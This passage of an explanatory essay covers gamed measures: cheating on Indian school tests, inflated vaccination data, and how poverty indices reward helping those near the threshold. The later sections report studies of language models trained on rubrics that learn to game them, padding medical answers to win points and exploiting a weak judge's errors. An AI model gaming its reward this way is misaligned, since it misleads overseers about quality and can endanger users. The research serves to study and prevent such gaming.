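Singh and Berg think cheating was the main cause of the gap, for two reasons. First, they sent observers into 51 classrooms during official tests and saw pupils copying in 50 of them. Teachers left the room in 20, and many gave hints or helped pupils correct their answers. Second, the gap was only half as large in mathematics and about a quarter as large in Hindi in Grade 8, where the state had introduced several versions of the test paper and sent the answers to another school for marking. Pupils might have tried harder in the official test, or revised for it and then forgotten what they had learned, but that would not explain such a sharp drop in one grade.

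Teachers had reasons to cheat even though nothing formal depended on the result. One teacher told the researchers that if he honestly gave his pupils a C, someone from the administration would come "with a stick asking why". A good result brought no such visit. The local office took credit for it and passed it up through the block and district offices to the state, where officials saw on their website that the school was doing well. Honest marking also took effort, and inflated marks carried no penalty. The teacher was responding to a reward that the state had never intended to offer.

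The inflation was greatest for weaker pupils, so the test was worst at identifying the children it was supposed to help. Between 2012–13 and 2016–17, the share of schools with failing grades fell from 21 to 3 per cent, but independent surveys found no comparable improvement. Singh and Berg think the inflated figures may have been worse than having none, because they delayed recognition of how little children were learning.

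The official results still contained some information, because schools and pupils that ranked high in the official test also tended to rank high in the independent one. Officials had paid attention only to grades, so nobody had much reason to manipulate the rankings. If the state began to reward schools for their rank, the rankings might become less reliable too.

### Tablets and an official from outside

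Singh (2020) also tested a remedy in *Myths of Official Measurement*, an earlier paper with the same main title. The experiment included fourth-grade pupils in more than 2,400 government and private schools in Andhra Pradesh. In 768 randomly chosen schools, staff gave several versions of the test on paper, and graders marked them centrally. In the other 1,694, pupils answered the same questions on tablets that a local education official brought to the school. Independent staff then retested pupils in 117 of the schools.

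Pupils who took the official test on paper scored 16 to 20 percentage points higher than in the retest, despite the precautions. Those who took it on tablets did slightly worse than in the retest, perhaps because the devices were unfamiliar, though most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

Singh also used a statistical method from Italy that flags a class if its results are suspicious in several ways, such as high marks with little variation, few blank answers and many pupils giving the same answer. The method flagged 38 to 43 per cent of the classes that took the test on paper and 2 to 5 per cent of those that used tablets.

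The experiment changed two things at once, the device and the presence of someone from outside the school, so it can't show how much each contributed. It does show that a government can get nearly honest results on a large scale, since its own officials ran the tests in both groups. The retest could not detect drilling, though, because a class drilled on likely questions would do well both times.

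### Tidier figures that are still too high

Vaccination reports did not become more accurate as donors learned about these problems. WHO and UNICEF review each country's figures every year and adjust those that conflict with other evidence. The Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism* examined these adjustments from 1999 to 2017. Their average size, ignoring direction, stayed at around six percentage points for poorer countries. In 1999 the upward and downward adjustments roughly cancelled out, but by 2017 WHO and UNICEF were lowering the figures from low-income countries by six points on average, and those from lower-middle-income countries by three. They cut more than a quarter of low-income countries' figures by at least ten points and raised about 1 per cent by as much.

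The Center says it doesn't know why. WHO and UNICEF may have become stricter, in which case the reports may not have got worse. Gavi's payment per child can't easily explain the trend, because Gavi suspended the scheme in 2008, though some later grants also depended on performance.

*Data quality of reported child immunization coverage in 194 countries* (Rau, Lüdecke and colleagues, 2022), a study led by WHO staff, checked reports from 2000 to 2019 for missing numbers, coverage of 100 per cent or more, sudden jumps and faulty arithmetic. The probability that a report had a serious anomaly fell by about 5 per cent a year, fastest in Africa, and did not differ significantly between countries with and without Gavi's support. This decline doesn't necessarily mean that reports became less inflated, because most of the checks test whether a country's figures are complete and consistent. A ministry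 that enters its numbers more carefully will pass more of them, even if its reported coverage is still 20 points too high.

More recent comparisons find the same bias. *Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling Approaches for Combining Information From Multiple Data Sources* reports that surveys still tend to give lower coverage than official figures in every region of the world. In Ethiopia, administrative coverage for the third dose of a combined vaccine containing DTP averaged 99 per cent, while a 2019 survey found 61 per cent. According to *Estimating immunization coverage at the district level*, 477 of 1,031 Ethiopian districts had reported coverage above 100 per cent.

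### Checking the fact behind the number

People who gained nothing from a high figure found all these gaps in much the same way, by going back to households or classrooms and checking. They could do this because each item depended on a checkable fact, such as whether a child had received three doses or whether a pupil could answer a question. Murray drew the practical conclusion for donors in 2008, saying that "independent, contestable measurement needs to become a condition of funding".

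Objective-list targets have this advantage, at least when their items are as concrete as a vaccination. An independent interviewer could catch a clinic that invented its patient-satisfaction forms, but not one that had lowered its patients' expectations, because those patients would truthfully say they were satisfied. A rubric for a language model can have the same advantage. If the judge (the model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion) credits an answer with a correct diagnosis it doesn't contain, a doctor who reads the answer can find the mistake.

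The advantage shrinks as items become more abstract. A surveyor can't tell whether a person has what Nussbaum calls practical reason by looking at a card. Even for concrete items, the second measurement has its own errors, as the dispute over mothers' memories shows. It is also independent only if the people who make it don't depend on the result.

Checking need not cover everyone, though. Retests in 117 schools were enough to show how inflated the paper-based test results in Andhra Pradesh were. Getting checked figures quickly is harder. Gavi chose administrative data partly because managers need figures promptly, and surveys also need continued funding. The Democratic Republic of the Congo carried out its last vaccination survey in 2024, on children born in 2023, and planned the next for 2026. Between surveys, its vaccination programme had little data except the clinics' own reports.

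## Adding the items up: how strong scores hide failures

Even when every figure on a list is accurate, judging whether things have improved overall requires a rule for combining the items. Governments can do without one because the development goals have no official total, but a developer who trains a language model on a rubric needs one, because training requires a single number to tell better answers from worse ones. Any such rule makes some improvements count more than others, and so determines the easiest way to raise the total. Many rules also allow *compensation*, in which a high score on one item makes up for failure on another.

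### Counting people below a line

The simplest rule is to set a threshold and count who falls short. The first Millennium target did this for income, aiming to halve the proportion of people who lived on less than a dollar a day. Economists call that proportion the poverty *headcount*, and it is still widely used. *Beyond a single metric* (Alkire, Nogales and Ouagague, 2026) puts the number of people below the World Bank's current line of $3 a day at 971 million across 108 countries.

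*Poverty* (Sen, 1976) proposed a measure to avoid the faults of those in use. Sen required a poverty measure to rise when a poor person gets poorer or gives money to someone who is poor but better off. The headcount can fail both tests. Suppose one person's income is 0.95 of the poverty line, another's is 0.40, and an official has 0.05 to give away. A person's *poverty gap* is the distance from their income to the line, and squaring it gives extra weight to large gaps.

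| What the official does | People below the line | Sum of gaps | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0.65 | 0.3625 |
| Gives 0.05 to the person at 0.95 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.3600 |
| Gives 0.05 to the person at 0.40 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.3050 |
| Takes 0.05 from the person at 0.40 and gives it to the person at 0.95 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.4225 |

An official judged by the headcount has an incentive to help the person who is nearly out of poverty. The sum of gaps falls by the same amount whoever gets the money, while the squared gap falls 23 times as much if the poorer person gets it. The last row is the most worrying, because taking money from the poorest person and giving it to the less poor one halves the headcount and leaves the sum of gaps unchanged. Only the squared gap gets worse. Sen's own measure also put more weight on the poorest, but it did so by ranking poor people's incomes.

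The same incentive exists wherever success means reaching a threshold. The minimum level in reading and mathematics under the Sustainable Development Goals gives a ministry a reason to concentrate on children just below it and neglect those who can't read at all.

### Averages and the Human Development Index

An average gives credit for progress at any level, but it also lets a high score on one item offset a low score on another. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes the best-known example, the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), each country gets a score between 0 and 1 for each of the three, based on where it falls between a fixed minimum and maximum. For life expectancy these are 20 and 85 years, so Benin, at 60.8 years, scores (60.8 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.628.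 The income score uses logarithms, so an extra dollar counts for less in a richer country.

Until 2010, the index was the arithmetic mean of the three scores. Since then it has been the geometric mean:

$$H_{\text{old}} = \frac{I_1 + I_2 + I_3}{3}, \qquad H_{\text{new}} = (I_1 \times I_2 \times I_3)^{1/3}.$$

A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets a respectable-looking 0.63 under the old formula, an arithmetic mean, and 0.43 under the new one, a geometric mean. The incentives change too. Raising the weakest score from 0.1 to 0.2 used to add as much as raising one of the others from 0.9 to 1.0, and now adds about seven times as much. The choice of formula makes little difference for a country with fairly even scores. Benin's scores of 0.628, 0.396 and 0.550 give 0.515 under the new formula and would have given 0.525 under the old one.

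The reform left some compensation in place. The education score is still the arithmetic mean of two parts, the years of schooling adults have had and the years a child starting school now can expect. Benin scores 0.213 on the first and 0.578 on the second. UNDP defends the averaging on the grounds that many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to get every child into school. But expected years are calculated from enrolment figures, which are among the easiest statistics to inflate.

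Martin Ravallion, an economist who directed research at the World Bank, made the more basic objection that any index combining income with life expectancy puts an implicit price on a year of life. That price is the extra income needed to keep the index constant if life expectancy falls by a year. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated that it was $0.51 per person per year in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that shortened lives in Zimbabwe by a year on average but raised annual income by 52 cents per person would have raised the country's index.

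The price is so low because of how the geometric mean treats a score close to zero. A small rise in the score $I_k$ increases the index at the rate

$$\frac{\partial H_{\text{new}}}{\partial I_k} = \frac{H_{\text{new}}}{3 I_k},$$

so the weakest item always counts most. That was the point of the reform. But Zimbabwe's weakest item was income, which was barely above the minimum that UNDP had chosen, and next to it a year of life counted for almost nothing. In *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world’s worst Human Development Index?*, Ravallion worked out what it would take to catch up with the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years, or 41 years of schooling per person, or an income of $240 a year. Only the last was possible, although UNDP had created the index partly to draw attention away from economic growth.

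Francisco Rodriguez defended the new index in a public exchange, arguing that its implied money values were irrelevant and that calculating them was incorrect. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that UNDP had changed the formula precisely because it disliked the old trade-offs, so it could hardly call trade-offs irrelevant. For predicting gaming, Ravallion is right, because a government that wanted a better ranking would respond to the formula even if UNDP did not mean to price a year of life at 51 cents.

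Ravallion agreed that the old formula had let strong scores compensate too much for weak ones. He preferred an index proposed by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which applies diminishing returns to each score and then adds the results. With square roots, for example, raising a score from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about two and a half times as much as raising one from 0.9 to 1.0. Weak items still get priority, but health gains no longer add almost nothing to the index when income is very low. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, also supports the criticism of the geometric mean. Under that formula, an extra year of life adds more to the index of a rich, educated country than to that of a poor one with the same life expectancy, and Anand thinks a life should count equally in both.

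### Who counts as poor on ten items?

The Human Development Index uses national averages, so it can't show whether the same families are short of both food and schooling. The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which UNDP publishes with the University of Oxford, takes all its information on a household from a single survey, so it can count problems that occur together in that household. According to UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026), 1.2 billion people in 108 countries are poor by this measure, or 18.9 per cent of those countries' population.

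The index has ten indicators. Undernourishment, the death of a child, lack of schooling among older members and a child out of school each have a weight of 1/6. Six indicators of living standards, such as electricity and sanitation, have a weight of 1/18 each. (The one for water asks only for an improved source within half an hour's round trip, so the weakness of the Millennium indicator survives here.) Adding up the weights of a household's deprivations gives its score, and everyone in it counts as poor if the score is at least 1/3. The index is then

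$$\text{MPI} = H \times A,$$

where $H$ is the share of people who are poor and $A$ is the average score among them.

In the first of UNDP's four imaginary example households, a child has died and the family cooks with wood or a similar fuel. Its score is 1/6 + 1/18, or 22.2 per cent, so it doesn't count as poor, though UNDP would class it as vulnerable to poverty. A family lacking all six living-standard items would count as poor even if everyone in it was healthy and educated. Nussbaum sets a separate threshold for each capability, so she would presumably not let adequate housing and schooling offset the death of a child. But if any single deprivation made a household count as poor, most families in some countries would be classed as poor, and it would be hard to tell who needs help first.

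Including $A$ makes the index better than a plain headcount, because helping a very poor household improves the figure even if it stays poor. But the index can still improve more when aid goes to a household near the poverty threshold than when it goes to the worst-off household. The third household in UNDP's example has five members and a score of 38.9 per cent. One member is undernourished, and the household lacks electricity, adequate sanitation, safe water and clean cooking fuel. Suppose an aid agency gives it electricity and a toilet. Its score drops to 27.8 per cent, so it no longer counts as poor, and the index no longer counts its remaining problems, including the hunger. The index for the four households falls from 0.450 to 0.353. Giving two living-standard items to the worst-off household, which has seven members and a score of 72.2 per cent, would lower the index only to 0.411.

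The arithmetic rewards choosing households this way, but that doesn't show that any government has done so. Officials would need to know each family's score, and the surveys cover only a sample.

### A medical checklist added up

In training, nobody has to work out the cheapest route to a higher score, because the process finds it by trial and error. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes what happened when researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics. Each question came with a checklist of around thirty criteria. A judge marked each criterion as met ($s_i = 1$) or not ($s_i = 0$), and the reward was

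$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The weight $w_i$ is negative if the criterion describes a fault. Dividing by the positive weights means that an answer with every merit and no faults scores 1.

The researchers tested the trained model with HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria written by doctors. They used two scores out of 100. *Coverage* uses detailed checklists for each conversation, much like those used in training. *Appropriateness* uses criteria held out for testing and measures whether the answer gets the important decision right for this user, for instance by stating clearly that they need emergency care.

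Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote about four times as much. When one user wrote only that their baby had a fever, it replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, including one against wordy or unclear emergency referrals. Judges that compared whole answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model. One preferred it in 66 per cent of the cases where it had a stable preference, and a judge from another company did in 94 per cent.

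Adding up the items rewards this behaviour because easy and difficult criteria can be worth the same number of points. Reminding a patient to drink water takes no skill, while deciding whether she needs an ambulance does, and a model that often gets the ambulance decision wrong can make up the points with more easy reminders. The researchers found this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scoring them again. Naming an item from the checklist without discussing it added 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered the score by 0.9, about as much as the score moved when they paraphrased an answer. So a model could drop its main recommendation, mention one more medical term and still score several points higher.

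### Criteria that must hold together

The researchers' remedy, which they call ProRubric, sorts the criteria into between two and five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If $q_i$ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion $i$ (for a fault, when the fault is absent), the reward is

$$R_{\text{grouped}} = \frac{W_1 g_1 + W_2 g_2 + \dots + W_K g_K}{W_1 + W_2 + \dots + W_K}.$$

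Here $K$ is the number of groups, and $W_k$ is the total weight of the criteria in group $k$, ignoring minus signs. The group's score $g_k$ is the product of the $q_i$ for those criteria, so it is zero if any of them fails. For example, a rubric might have three criteria about an emergency and three about general advice, all with equal weight. An answer that meets every criterion except "go to hospital now" scores 5/6 when the criteria are summed and 1/2 when they are grouped.

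ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description that ends in a *failure clause*, a condition that makes the group fail whatever else the answer contains. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the group on recognising an emergency fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. The judge reads the description and gives one verdict for the whole group.

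The researchers trained versions of the model with this reward and several others. All the trained results below are averages of three runs.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
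| Sum, with new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark from 1 to 10 | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 | 9,600 |

Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The full method, ProRubric, did slightly better. It also had higher coverage than the sum, so its gain in appropriateness didn't come from leaving things out. Results for a model twice the size were similar, with 29.5 for the sum and 45.8 for ProRubric.

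### Was the sum to blame?

Length seems to explain little of the summed model's weakness, even though doctors may dislike long answers whatever they contain. Cutting the model's answers by 42 per cent barely changed their appropriateness. When the researchers gave the summed model and the ProRubric model the same tight length limit, a judge that saw no rubric preferred ProRubric's answer in 83 per cent of the medical cases it could decide.

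The result could also have come from a quirk of the main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from a different company, ranked eleven versions of the model in nearly the same order, though it gave much lower scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also agreed with doctors' verdicts almost as well as doctors agreed with one another, scoring 0.62 on a standard measure, compared with 0.65 for the average doctor. A judge from the same family as the one used in training showed a much smaller loss of appropriateness, from 78.0 to 69.8. A developer who checked the model with such a judge would therefore have underestimated the damage.

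Better weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of the critical criteria, gave no points for formatting or duplicates, and deducted points for needless tests, yet appropriateness stayed at about 25. They also penalised the model for moving away from its untrained behaviour. A strong penalty brought the summed model's appropriateness back up to 49.3, but coverage fell to 28.4, close to where it started. With a milder penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while the summed model scored 27.9 and 27.7.

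These comparisons make a good case that summing did much of the harm in medicine, but they don't rule out a problem with the criteria themselves. When the researchers added a criterion to the summed checklist requiring the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping the original criteria achieved. They excluded this version from their method because the added criterion is so close to what the held-out criteria test. That is fair when comparing methods, but the improvement still means that the original rubric had a gap.

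Summing also did less damage outside medicine. On a separate set of four general criteria, it lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, and raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved. In science, regrouping the criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while rewriting them with ProRubric's method recovered 7.5.

The most awkward result for any reward of this kind came from fine-tuning a model to imitate examples, without any reward. Each example was the best of six answers according to a rubric score. The fine-tuned model scored 66.3 for appropriateness, well above the untrained model, and matched ProRubric on HealthBench's detailed checklists. It did worse on a medical exam and on science questions. Still, the result suggests that a rubric can be good enough to choose among existing answers and yet fail when a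 model trains against it for hundreds of steps.

### Why did appropriateness stay below the untrained model?

ProRubric recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points that the sum had lost. Part of the remaining gap reflects a strength of the untrained model, whose short, cautious answers missed most of the detailed criteria but seldom buried the main advice.

The researchers attribute this to the groups still being summed, which lets one group compensate for another. In the car accident example, recognising the emergency has a weight of 59 out of 233, so an answer that failed that group completely and passed the other three would still score 75 per cent. Extra material also still raises the score, and ProRubric's answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

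But putting all the criteria into a single group made no difference (36.9 against 36.8), when it should have helped a lot if compensation between groups were the main cause. That version learned from a weak signal, which may have hidden some benefit. Its answers were also nearly as long, probably because a longer answer is more likely to contain everything the judge checks for. The better explanation seems to be that none of these rewards penalized unwanted material enough. Consistent with this, adding the scope criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1, though that was still 11 points below the untrained model.

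### What an all-or-nothing rule costs

The experiment supports part of Nussbaum's case against trading one central capability for another, since the summed score rose while the model failed at what mattered most. It gives less support to a strict ban on trade-offs, because partial credit for each group worked as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did a single overall mark that let the judge weigh strengths against weaknesses freely. Under all three rewards, no criterion earns points entirely by itself. Nussbaum's claim is also a moral one about what governments owe each citizen, so no result about test scores could establish it.

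Strict rules also cause practical problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same question, and the model learns from the differences in their rewards. With a single group, the eight rewards were identical about two thirds of the time, so the model had nothing to learn from in those cases. Similarly, if a poor country failed four of ten thresholds and then fixed one, an all-or-nothing score would still be zero, and its government would have little to show for the effort.

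Grouping also brings back the incentive Sen found in the headcount. If the criteria in a group are independent, getting better at one raises the expected reward in proportion to the probability of meeting all the others. In a group of four, if the model meets each of the other three half the time, going from never meeting the fourth to always meeting it adds an eighth of the group's weight to the expected reward. If it meets each of the others 95 per cent of the time, the same improvement adds 86 per cent. Training therefore favours groups that are nearly complete, much as the headcount favours people just below the line. The researchers found that the model completed groups one criterion short more often than those further behind, but the same was true when they summed the criteria, so these groups may simply have been easier to finish.

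Once an answer fails a group, further errors in that group can't lower its score. Deleting the key advice from an answer lowered scores by 2.2 points under ProRubric, more than under the sum but still surprisingly little for the most important part of the answer. A likely reason is that many of those answers had already failed the relevant group.

In some tasks, strong items should be able to make up for weak ones. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions where a good answer covers many separate findings, ProRubric scored 61.1, compared with 62.9 for the sum. ProRubric tended to summarise the main approaches and leave out unusual ones. A literature review that misses one study out of thirty is still useful, but advice that covers thirty points about a fever and obscures the need for a doctor may be dangerous. Whoever writes the rubric has to know which kind of task it is for.

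## Language models trained on checklists

Scoring an answer with a rubric requires someone to write the criteria and a judge to decide which ones the answer meets. Both steps can go wrong. A model can earn points that a careful judge would have refused or, when the criteria are flawed, points that any judge would grant even as its answers get worse. Recent experiments make it possible to distinguish these two problems.

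### From a question to a reward

Rubric training repeats the same steps for thousands of questions:

1. A person, or more often another language model, writes criteria for a good answer to the question and gives each one a weight.
2. The trained model writes several answers, often 8 or 16.
3. A judge reads each answer and marks every criterion as met or not.
4. A formula turns the marks into one number, the reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

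Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the formula

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, again negative for a fault, and the mark $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion applies to the answer and 0 otherwise. This formula awards points for avoiding a fault, whereas the one in the experiment with summed medical criteria deducts points for committing one. Suppose a medical question has three criteria: the correct diagnosis (weight 5), advice to go to hospital (weight 3) and an invented dose (weight −2).

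| Answer | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, hospital advice, no invented dose | (5 + 3 + 2) / 10 | 1.0 |
| Correct diagnosis, hospital advice, invented dose | (5 + 3 + 0) / 10 | 0.8 |
| Correct diagnosis, no hospital advice, no invented dose | (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 | 0.7 |
| Blank page | (0 + 0 + 2) / 10 | 0.2 |

If the judge mistook "rest and see how you feel" for advice to go to hospital, the third answer would get full marks through a judge error. The first answer would also keep its full marks if the model added two pages of irrelevant advice, in this case because the rubric omits relevance.

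People write few of these lists. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria per question, based on a reference answer, and to label each essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked less well because it missed what mattered for each question. But with tens of thousands of separate lists, nobody can defend each one publicly, as Robeyns wanted for a list of capabilities.

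### Why developers adopted rubrics

In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers and becomes more likely to produce the kind that score well. This works best when a program can check the result. A program can compare a mathematics answer with a known solution or run code against tests, but it can't check most medical advice this way.

Developers can train a reward model on human comparisons instead of using a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues object that these models need many comparisons and tend to pick up the raters' biases and superficial features such as length and formatting. A rubric is easy to inspect and lets a judge answer one narrow question at a time. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics can help even when a program can check the final answer, because a correct answer may rest on bad reasoning.

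### Checklists compared with reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the most direct comparisons of the two methods. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each of many real user requests. In one version of the experiment, a larger model scored each pair of answers against a checklist for that request, and a program helped with the items that code could check. In two other versions, a leading reward model scored the answers. The small model then learned to favour the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

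| Test | Before this training | Skywork reward model | ArmoRM reward model | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench (meeting detailed requirements) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (meeting every requirement at once) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (whole answers compared) | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
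| AlpacaEval (whole answers compared) | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 36.2 |

Only training on checklists improved the model on all five tests. But the three tests where it did best measure whether an answer meets explicit requirements, which is what a checklist trains a model to do. When a judge compared whole answers, training with the Skywork reward model did better, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. About half of that margin disappears when AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length, so some of it came from longer answers.

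The reward models were also better than the checklists at predicting which of two answers people prefer. On difficult chat questions, Skywork picked the preferred answer 89.9 per cent of the time and the checklists 80.7 per cent. On safety questions, the figures were 93.0 and 71.4 per cent. So a reward model, like a medical rubric, can be better at choosing between existing answers than at guiding training.

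Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, offer an explanation. In the standard theory of this kind of training, the trained model gives an answer the probability

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{answer}) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(\text{answer}) \times e^{r/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its old behaviour. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that scores 0.9 gains on an answer that scores 0.5 by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. Training therefore concentrates on the answers with the highest scores, and mistakes about those answers do most of the damage. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward that ranks only the best tenth of answers correctly can be almost as good as a perfect one, while a reward that is wrong only about the best answers fails as training continues. This applies to rubrics as much as to reward models.

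Gunjal and colleagues report that rubrics improved scores by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, compared with a judge that marked each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Later papers often cite this as evidence for rubrics, but Gunjal and colleagues did not test a trained reward model. Part of the benefit came from the reference answers. In a separate test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a model trained on marks given without a rubric scored 23.9. The score rose to 31.7 when the judge saw a reference answer, 32.0 when it used a rubric written without one, and 35.9 when it used a rubric based on one.

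Zhang and colleagues compared rubrics with a reward model on health questions. The model trained with the reward model scored 30.4 on HealthBench, and the one trained with rubrics written from the question alone scored 30.0. The rubric-trained model also won less often against a stronger model's answers, 21.7 per cent of the time compared with 26.8 per cent. Rubrics did better only after GPT-4.1 compared several pairs of excellent answers and added criteria to distinguish them, which raised the HealthBench score to 35.1 and the win rate to 34.4 per cent. The reward model was at a disadvantage, however, because it learned from about 5,000 comparisons, while some reward models use up to 20 million.

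These results make a reasonable case for carefully written checklists, especially where human comparisons are scarce, but they don't show that checklists in general resist gaming. In Zhang and colleagues' longer runs, models trained on unrefined rubrics improved early and then got rapidly worse. In Viswanathan and colleagues' first experiments, the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. They then added a criterion to every checklist that the answer should address the request directly and leave out irrelevant material, so their published results come from checklists they had already corrected once. Their method also limited the opportunity for gaming, because the model learned from pairs of answers it had written beforehand and could not keep trying new ones against the judge.

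### When the judge is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues studied gaming directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. For each set, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and changed nothing else. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no influence on training, then checked the judges' verdicts on questions that the model had not trained on.

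On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority about 83 per cent of criteria in medicine and 76 per cent in science. The strong judge agreed about 92 per cent in both. To see what training did with the remaining errors, the researchers looked every 25 steps at the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit. They calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}.$$

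| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in the medical training with the weak judge, the panel judged nearly two thirds of the model's apparent new progress to be false. The panel gave higher scores to models two and four times as large, but their exploitation rates also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points, so the more capable models were no less likely to exploit the judge.

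Training produced real learning at first, but gaming gradually overtook it. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200 and then fell to 27.7. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 and stayed near that score. The weak judge's own scores did not show the decline, because they kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

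Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that does not need a panel. They showed the model the rubric, let it write an answer, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answer without seeing the rubric. This gap narrowed while the model was improving and stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

They also sorted about 53,000 false credits by type. In 36 per cent of cases, the criterion required several things and the judge gave credit to an answer that met only some of them. In 35 per cent, the judge gave credit for something the answer had only implied, or had stated without the required explanation. In the other 29 per cent, the answer covered a related point or the same broad topic but didn't make the required claim.

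A criterion from Gunjal and colleagues' medical data shows how easily the first type can happen. For a question about treating a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, the criterion requires the answer to calculate the full dose of sodium bicarbonate, 780 units, and then note that the doctor should adjust it for safety. The reference answer recommends about 150 units in the first four hours. A hurried judge could give the point for the correct arithmetic even if the answer recommended the full dose.

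The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were almost the same. This suggests that the types of error come from the difficulty of checking such criteria, and that a better judge mainly makes them rarer. The nearest parallel in the development record is false reporting by clinics and schools, since in both cases something is recorded that never happened. Clinics and schools file the false reports themselves, whereas the model only has to write the kind of answer that the judge misreads, and training will lead it to such answers without anyone intending it.

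The amount of gaming that remained under the strong judge is less certain than the table suggests. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. On a standard measure of agreement, the panel members scored between 79 and 82 out of 100, and the strong judge scored 80. The strong judge therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, so some of the 15 to 28 per cent may be the panel's mistakes. The weak judge scored lower, at 76 in medicine and 75 in science, which makes the finding about it easier to trust. The researchers also ran each configuration only once, so a repeat could give somewhat different figures.

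### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a perfect judge might not have solved the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and asked the panel of three models to compare its answers with those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of the questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it didn't. The same three models made both sets of comparisons, so a difference in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal.

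Without the rubric, the panel gave these average ratings from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

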